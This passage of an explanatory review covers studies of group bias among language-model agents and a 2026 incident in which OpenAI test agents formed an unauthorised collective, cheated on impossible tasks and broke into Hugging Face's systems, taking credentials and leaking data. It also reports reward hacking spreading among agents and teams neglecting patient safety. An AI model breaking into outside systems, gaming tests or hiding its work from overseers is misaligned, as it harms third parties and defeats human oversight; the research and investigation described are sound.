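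*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) finds similar biases in Chinese. Training models to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in how positive their sentences were, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent.

To find out whether group bias affects behaviour, experimenters have to give models chances to help or harm each other. A model's rude sentence about "them" isn't enough evidence, because people often use "they" when complaining, and a model can continue a complaint without treating itself as a member of any group.

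### Five hundred turns with a label

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated communities of 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Friendly acts raised a trust score that began at 0.5, and unfriendly acts lowered it. Lee tested six fairly small models, with the labels either hidden or visible.

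Agents treated both groups alike when the labels were hidden, but all six models directed more of their friendly acts at insiders when the labels were visible. The effect was largest for Qwen3, whose agents were about 15 percentage points more likely to compliment insiders than outsiders, 16 points more likely to cooperate with insiders, and 30 points less likely to stay neutral toward them.

The agents withheld help from outsiders, but no model criticised or gossiped more when the labels were visible, even though either would have been an easy way to do harm. This is only moderate evidence that the agents were not inclined to hurt anyone, because models trained to be polite may avoid criticism anyway.

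Withholding help still left outsiders worse off. In communities run on the Falcon model, average trust after 500 turns was 0.670 between members of the same group and 0.624 between members of different groups. When the labels were hidden, it was about 0.671 for everyone, so the labels reduced trust between groups without increasing it within them. Lee notes that an auditor who only counted compliments and criticisms would miss the bias, because it lies in who receives them.

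In a third version, Lee allowed each agent only two cooperative acts or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. With this limit, the average bias was lower in all six models, slightly in some and considerably in others. Some theories of group conflict predict that scarcity makes groups more hostile, but here each agent had its own allowance, so neither group could gain anything by depriving the other.

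### When the outsiders are human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave agents a task in which favouring an insider always took points from an outsider. They used 64 agents, all running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model and playing students at the same school. An agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The experimenters used three such tables, which differed in how much the outsider lost when the insider gained. Some of the choices were:

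| Column | Double penalty (insider / outsider) | Equal penalty | Half penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / −21 | 18 / 6 | 19 / −14 |
| 4 | 6 / −9 | 15 / 9 | 7 / −8 |
| 7 | 0 / 0 | 12 / 12 | −2 / −2 |
| 13 | −21 / 12 | 7 / 18 | −14 / 19 |

An even-handed agent would choose column 7, and lower columns favour the insider. These are the average choices:

| Recipients | Double penalty | Equal penalty | Half penalty |
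|---|---|---|---|
| Two insiders | 6.78 | 6.84 | 6.78 |
| An insider and an outsider, both agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| An insider and an outsider said to be human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |

When the other group also consisted of agents, the allocators clearly favoured their own side, and outsiders often lost points as a result. This goes further than withholding compliments, but it doesn't show hostility. In all three tables, column 1 gives the insider the most points, so an agent that cared only about insiders would choose it without wanting to hurt anyone. In the equal-penalty table, even an agent that cared about outsiders nine-tenths as much as insiders would choose column 1. To detect hostility, the experimenters would have needed a column that hurt the outsider more while giving the insider less.

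The agents' choices also fit favouritism better than spite. Agents moved furthest from the middle in the half-penalty table, where the insider gained most for each point the outsider lost. One agent's stated reason for picking column 1 there was to support its classmate as much as possible.

Agents may also have expected something in return, as people do in Yamagishi's theory. According to their prompt, they would receive nothing from their own choice, but their final result depended on how many points others gave them.

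The bias disappeared when the experimenters told agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a norm of treating people fairly, which overrode its usual preference for its own group. The bias returned when the experimenters planted false beliefs that led the agents to doubt that the humans were real. The norm seems to protect people only while an agent believes it is dealing with them, and an agent that meets people only through text may have no way to check whether they are human.

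### Why free points exaggerate bias

In these experiments, agents gave away points they couldn't have kept. The same is true of Lee's minimal-group study, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, in which agents with arbitrary labels favoured their own group in a single allocation. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether the bias persists when agents have to give something up to be generous.

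Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. In one version it had to give all ten points away, and in the other it could keep some or all of them.

The main measure is the gap, up to ten points, between what the insider and the outsider received. The label effect is how much the gap grows when an agent with no log sees the group labels. The history effect is how much more it grows when the agent also has the log. Chen ran these tests on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The table gives some of the results.

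| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
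| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a large label effect in the free version. Letting agents keep points reduced their median effect from about 6 to about 2.

When an agent has to give points away, its choice shows which recipient it prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose an agent values an insider's point at 0.51 of its own and an outsider's at 0.50. If it has to give away ten points, it does best by giving them all to the insider, who then gets ten more than the outsider. If it can keep the points, an agent with the same preferences keeps all ten, and the gap between insider and outsider is zero.

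When agents have no points of their own at stake, the prompt's wording also encourages extreme choices. Chen found that more than half of the splits were all-or-nothing when the prompt reminded agents that they would receive nothing either way. Deleting that reminder reduced the share to 25%, and letting agents keep points reduced it to zero. Chen suggests that having nothing at stake invites a model to act out its group membership.

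Models have also been trained on descriptions of experiments like these, and may recognise them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, often refused to divide points by group. In one version it refused 24% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when the experimenters gave it a personality to play. When it did answer, it showed modest favouritism. An average that leaves out refusals therefore describes only the cases in which the model answered.

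Chen's comparison may understate how much the label matters once points are valuable. In the free version, a gap of 6.2 means that GPT-4.1 mini gave the insider about 8.1 points and the outsider 1.9. In the costly version, it kept about four points, so a gap of 1.8 means it gave the insider about 3.9 and the outsider 2.1. The outsider received about two points in both versions, so the points the agent kept came almost entirely out of the insider's share.

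### What the agents had seen

In the costly version, the log mattered more than the label for most models. The history effect was clearly positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and was about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. It usually grew with the number of rounds in the log, although two versions of GPT-5.6 showed almost the full effect after two rounds. The effect also extended to strangers, as an agent that had watched Circles favour Circles then favoured a Circle it had never met over an unfamiliar Square.

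Part of this effect comes from greater generosity. Agents typically kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a log, but most models kept fewer than three with a log. This left more points to give away, so the gap could grow even if the agents divided them in the same proportions. Generosity can't be the whole explanation, because several models with a log gave the insider every point they didn't keep.

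To find out what agents inferred from the log, Chen replaced the real log with invented histories. The table shows the gap in the costly version for four of these histories.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | The agent's group favours the other group | Groups favour themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
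| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents copied what they had seen. After a history of equal sharing, they hardly favoured either group, and after seeing their own group favour the other, all 18 models favoured outsiders. This is difficult to explain as fixed loyalty to one's own group, or as a model repeating what it has read about minimal groups.

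In the last column, the group's behaviour conflicts with the individuals' behaviour. The 11 stronger OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, but the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider. Chen concludes that agents conform to their group's behaviour unless they know enough about an individual to judge that individual separately.

However, the stronger models may mostly have been returning favours to individuals. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured the outsider by about nine points whether its whole group had behaved that way or only the two candidates had acted out of character. The better evidence for conformity comes from strangers, because agents had no favours to return to them.

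A model that treats outsiders fairly among copies of itself might stop doing so among agents that favour their own groups. In the live games, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions. All the agents in its community behaved this way, so none of them saw any favouritism to copy. When an invented history showed others favouring their own groups, Astra did the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, but Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders much more readily than favouritism to insiders. However, Chen tested for this copying with written histories, not with mixed groups of models.

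### Threat and betrayal

One might expect an attack to turn favouritism into hostility. Psychologists call a danger to a group's safety or resources a "realistic" threat, as opposed to a threat to its values. Chen cites a simulation study by Abdurahman and colleagues, *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), which reports that threat drove hostility.

Chen's own agents responded less consistently. In an invented five-round history, the other group excluded them, blamed them and took their points. This had no general effect on how much they favoured insiders over outsiders, as the gap grew by 2.4 points for GPT-4o but shrank by 2.0 for GPT-5.1. When there was also a neutral third group, many agents gave up three of their ten points to leave their group, and most of those that left joined the neutral one. They seemed to choose safety over victory, but they had no way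 to retaliate, so the experiment could have missed a willingness to do so.

Mistreatment by insiders had a much clearer effect. With 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, an agent stopped sharing with the rest of its group when two members targeted it and the others went along. It usually kept eight or nine points for itself rather than giving them to outsiders. An apology or the return of the points helped restore its loyalty, but a public reprimand from the rest of the group generally worked best.

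For GPT-5.6 Terra, the later gap between insiders and outsiders was 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. Repairing trust within the team, which a developer might welcome, also meant here that the outsider received almost nothing.

When a member of their own group cheated, nearly all agents in 14 of the 15 models gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. They may have done this to punish the cheater or to protect their own reputation. Either way, the target was an insider who had done something wrong, so this isn't evidence that agents would give up points to hurt outsiders for belonging to another group.

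### What a point is worth

Chen's costly version is better than the free one because it gives the agent a competing use for its points. But a language model can't spend the points it keeps, and it may keep some simply because players in games usually do. Small changes in wording also affect the results. Rewriting the instructions as plain prose removed the history effect from GPT-4.1 mini, although nine stronger models showed it under every wording. Using the word "team" instead of "group" raised the label effect in the free version to its maximum in two models.

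These experiments can show clearly what changes an agent's behaviour, since the prompts can be identical apart from a label or a few lines of history. They give developers a reason to check whether deployed agents send more work, information or computing time to their own group. But developers can't use them to predict how large any such bias will be, because a deployed agent has a task to finish and instructions to follow, and it may have good reasons to prefer its teammates, who know the project.

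They also provide little evidence about harm, because the least that Chen's agents could give an outsider was nothing. An agent with an outsider weight of 0.9 would give nothing, and so would an indifferent or hostile agent. Zarov and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring hostility because its agents could spend tokens against a rival team.

### Loyalty over facts

Answering questions is closer to what deployed agents do. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would give up a correct answer to agree with someone like themselves. They gave each agent a persona, such as a job and a set of interests, and had it answer a question alone. The agent then heard from two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different one, and could change its answer.

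When the similar and dissimilar agents were both wrong, agents that had first answered correctly were more likely to adopt the similar agent's mistake. When only one of the two was right, agents improved much more if it was the similar one. Agents running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar agents. The preference for similar agents persisted when dissimilar agents outnumbered them three to one, and it was stronger in subjects that were harder for GPT-4o. It nearly disappeared when the experimenters removed the personas.

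However, a persona can carry real information about expertise. A nurse might reasonably trust another nurse on a medical question, so some of this preference could be sensible. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, avoided this problem by also using arbitrary blue and green groups. They tested 12 open models on nine kinds of task, and had seven other participants all give the same wrong answer.

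| Who gives the wrong answer | Share of trials in which the model adopts it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |
| AI participants, in a study that includes humans | 17.4% |
| Human participants, in the same study | 11.8% |

The colours mattered mainly because they led models to dismiss outsiders. This made the models more accurate here, since the outsiders were always wrong, but it could also lead them to dismiss a correct warning. As in Wang and colleagues' point-sharing experiment, models did not clearly penalise humans for being outsiders. They were still more likely to follow a mistaken group of AIs than a mistaken group of people.

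One participant who gave the right answer didn't always help, and a correction from an outsider may strengthen a team's mistake. Averaged over the different kinds of group, the model followed its own group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time when only an outsider answered correctly, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented.

Simple measures reduced the bias in both studies. In Lei and colleagues' study, the most effective was an instruction to judge arguments only on their merits. When Soffer and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, the models followed unlabelled participants in only 6.7% of trials, their own group in 8.1% and the other group in 5.6%. These differences were no longer statistically significant on average, although the colours still had a small effect.

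Neither study gave agents a way to harm outsiders. The direct damage was to the accuracy of the agents' own answers. This could still hurt other people, for example if a team ignored an outsider who had noticed that its work was dangerous.

### How individual bias can divide a population

A slight bias in each agent could have larger effects when many agents talk to each other repeatedly. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* with populations of 100 simple learning agents. Each agent has opinions on several yes-or-no questions and some degree of trust in every other agent. When an agent hears another's opinion, its trust in the speaker rises if they agree. It also moves towards the opinion if it trusts the speaker and away from it if it distrusts them.

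Caticha and colleagues then gave every agent one of two arbitrary labels and made some of the agents biased. A biased listener hears

perceived agreement = actual agreement + b, if the speaker has the same label

perceived agreement = actual agreement − b, if the speaker has the other label

Suppose b is 0.5. If an insider says something the listener mildly disagrees with, at −0.3, the listener perceives agreement of 0.2 and trusts the speaker more. If an outsider says something the listener mildly agrees with, at 0.3, the listener perceives disagreement of −0.2 and trusts the speaker less. If this happens often enough, the listener starts to distrust the outsider and move away from whatever the outsider says, so the misperceived disagreement becomes real.

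The outcome depends on the strength of the bias and on how many agents have it:

| Bias in the population | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Two camps that distrust each other, unrelated to the labels |
| Moderate bias towards one's own label, in nearly everyone | Two camps that follow the labels in both trust and opinion |
| Strong bias towards one's own label, in about half | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |
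| Bias towards the other label, in many agents | Agents distrust their own label, and no stable camps form |

Even an unbiased population splits into groups, so a division among agents isn't evidence that they started out biased. Bias determines whether the split follows the labels. Testing one agent could show how biased it is, but not whether a whole population will split along those labels.

The agents in the model are much simpler than language models. Caticha and colleagues checked the updating rule against a real language model, and the rule predicted the direction of 95% of 550 changes in opinion and 86% of 712 changes in trust. But they have not yet shown that populations of language models divide in these four ways. The simulated agents only talk and learn, so the model describes how distrust spreads but not whether anyone acts on it.

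Experiments with real language models confirm that groups can behave unlike their members. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) finds that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or reverse a model's original preference. The effects change with the number of agents in ways that are hard to predict, so a test on a small group may be a poor guide to a larger one.

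## Agents that formed a collective and broke into another company's systems

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they formed a group, divided up the work, and in some cases gave up their own chance of success to help the others. The incident wasn't a designed experiment, so it can't isolate the causes of the agents' behaviour, but it shows how a group of capable agents treated an outsider that had something they wanted.

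Most of what we know comes from three reports. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and OpenAI also published a longer technical report. The third is an independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

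The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have made that agent's reasoning look better than it was.

### From a request for help to an attack

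The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and some had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found a place to leave messages for other agents and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

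These agents had different tasks but a common interest in finding a way to cheat that would work on every task. They thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the test was graded. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could get data out of the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board.

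The 533 were a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched, and most had reached the board because they were already trying to cheat. So we can't conclude that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack another company if they had the chance. But very few agents held back once they were part of the group.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data to a public page. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. The agents had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test, so the attack did not improve their scores.

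### Orders, recruits and sacrifices

The agent that started the board had a limited computing budget. About ten hours later, it met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes. The newcomer became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many of the agents that received them delegated parts to others. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser.

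During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to particular lines of work. Agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other, with mixed success. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to pause. But Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that could no longer help them, and some spent part of their budget on problems that only other agents had.

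Some agents went further and ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruit tried to put off its experiment for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment, and the recruit apparently gave in. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but others urged it to sacrifice itself at once, and it agreed.

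This looks like the altruism in Choi and Bowles's model, where warriors risk death for their group, but most of these agents thought they had little to lose. Suppose an agent believes it has a 5% chance of passing, and that giving up that chance to run an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.05 expected passes and the others would gain 3, so it would run the experiment even if it valued another agent's pass at only a fiftieth of its own.

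When the risk was larger, at least one agent put itself first. It had invented one of these experiments and encouraged others to try it, but shortly before finishing its task, it calculated that a more ambitious version was too likely to make the agent fail, and removed what it had set up.

### What the agents thought about Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The analyst could tag an agent with several motives.

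| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was graded, or access to the grader | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computing systems the group could use | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

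The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully. Still, hurting Hugging Face is not among the motives, and most of them are about getting something from it. Helping other agents comes last, although agents may have taken the group's interest for granted without mentioning it.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the test's own server. Another acknowledged the same limit and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts very rarely changed what an agent did.

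But one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. A second realised it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept using the access it had. OpenAI quotes two more that saw what was happening on the board and declined to take part. It also says some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

In another case, the group restrained one of its members. While the group was breaking into a company's servers, one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the others to consent or veto, and it dropped the plan when one of them vetoed it. Perhaps the agents had learned a firmer rule against deceiving people than against breaking into computers.

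Other agents could also prompt a hesitant agent to continue. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling a human, and none where an agent tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority. Zarov and colleagues' trained teams also almost stopped reporting a cyberattack to humans, though many still considered it.

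### Was this hostility?

The agents seem to have lost interest in Hugging Face when they had nothing to gain from attacking it, whereas a hostile group would have gone on damaging it. The main organiser hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and turned to other work when agents found no connection. The attack as a whole also shrank when it produced nothing useful. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down.

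The choice of victims is also evidence against hostility to outsiders, because the agents attacked whatever seemed useful, regardless of who owned it. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained control of a research cluster. They had also broken into a program run by another company's customer because they thought it might contain answers.

Simple indifference doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. An agent with an outsider weight of zero would have no reason to wonder whether the attack was ethical, or to leave machines running for their owner's sake. The agents seem to have known a rule against harming third parties and set it aside when the attack looked useful and others were already taking part. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior, so we can't be sure how much the rule ever influenced them.

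The result for Hugging Face was nearly the same as if the agents had been indifferent, but the difference matters to a developer because teaching an agent that such attacks are wrong will do little good if it already knows. The agent needs to keep to the rule when its task is failing and other agents are urging it on.

### How cheating spreads

One agent's remark that its peers were "doing it" suggests that agents break a rule more readily when they see others break it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or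 stop and report the fault.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. These results come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the record showed | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (and nearly always rejected it) | 34% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
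| A cheat labelled accepted | 94% |

The record may have affected agents in two ways, by suggesting that cheating was acceptable and by showing them how to do it. Approval clearly mattered, because changing the label on the same code changed how many agents copied it. Even agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, so approval can't be the whole explanation.

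Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before anyone had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when it came afterwards.

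Cheating doesn't always spread. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

These experiments don't measure harm to outsiders, because nobody outside the team lost anything. But they make the participation rate in the Hugging Face attack less surprising, since agents there also had impossible tasks and saw others break a rule with apparent success. Agents in allocation games similarly copy how their group treats outsiders. Vaid's agents were ordinary finished models that received no further training, so this kind of copying doesn't require a team reward.

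### Where the collaboration came from

OpenAI says four behaviours contributed to the incident: cheating, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and taking on other agents' goals. It adds that the tests ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is strong. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

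When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had cheated more and more as training went on, by trying to search for hidden files and probe the limits of their tools. Some of these attempts had earned reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it, and received a high reward.

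Safeguards also reduced agents' tendency to compromise other systems. In preliminary tests after the incident, it fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The same training can evidently lead to very different behaviour in different settings.

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes some agents generalised from this training and began to collaborate when they didn't have the tool and weren't supposed to. This is the explanation most relevant to team reward. According to OpenAI's technical report, the unauthorised collaboration happened rarely during training, but training then reinforced it. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other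 agents, rose sharply.

This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with a similar model that had no multi-agent training. Part of the behaviour also has a more direct explanation. The model behind most of the attack trained during May and June, when agents were already using an earlier message board. It may have learned to use such boards by using that one, whatever first gave agents the idea.

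OpenAI also does not say that it rewarded agents for a team's joint result. In its technical report, it says only that the training involved situations "where collaborating with other agents is beneficial". That could equally describe a team reward or a reward for each agent's own success, as in Jha and colleagues' maze, where agents used each other's reports to reach their own goals. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

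Rewarding agents individually could even have taught them to help each other. If an agent asks for one answer, posts another for other agents to use, and then succeeds at its own task, training may reinforce everything it did in that attempt, including posting the answer. All copies of the model would then become more likely to post answers.

A lone agent had also shown some disregard for outsiders well before the July collective's attack. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed used someone else's exposed credentials without permission to look for it on Hugging Face. Working as a group made such behaviour far more effective, because the members pooled discoveries that probably none of them would have made alone. It may also have made doubts easier to dismiss.

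### When harm is nobody's job

Agents that saw the attack and thought reporting it wasn't their task behaved much like agents in a study of ordinary office work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part.

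The agents had to choose between two conflicting goals. Their program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for at most 14, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases. The patient records were synthetic, so no real patients were at risk.

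Teams generally made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender, teams let through more misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

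In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the models. Much of the difference came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Among runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only 4 points. The same explanation worked less well for the recommender.

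The patients are outsiders to the team, and each team member is a copy of the model that protected more of them when it worked alone. So a team can act as if it gave outsiders less weight than any member would alone, even if nobody has changed the members' values. A developer who tested only single agents would miss this.

Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first. Together, these two changes raised the teams' average score by 32 points, to slightly above the average for single agents. As in Vaid's experiments, the agents were finished models with a shared task, and nobody trained them on a team reward.

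### Agents that serve different people

A group of agents can also do harm when its members have no common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and had the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. For each agent, the other users are outsiders whose plans it can disrupt. In 77 scenarios, the researchers compared these groups with a single coordinator that served everyone.

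In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their agents' consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

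Runs with such interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, even though the interference looks like a clear case of harming outsiders. If an agent stops a job worth 2 so that one worth 5 can finish, the group gains 3. An agent that cared equally about all the users might do the same as one that cared only about its own. Knowing whose job the agent saved would help to tell the two apart.

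In another setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65 to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent acted against the request, for example by removing an item the user had asked for. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Much of this harm occurred because the agent that placed the final order didn't know about the request. It had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs the message hadn't arrived by the time the agent acted. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated failed runs with a rule that no agent could place the order until it had read its messages. With this rule, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% when the researchers repeated the runs without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures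 were 62% and 30%.

No change to an agent's outsider weight would have the same effect, because an agent can't take account of a loss it doesn't know about. But ignorance isn't the only cause, since the final order went against the request in roughly a third to nearly half of cases even when the request reached the agent in time.
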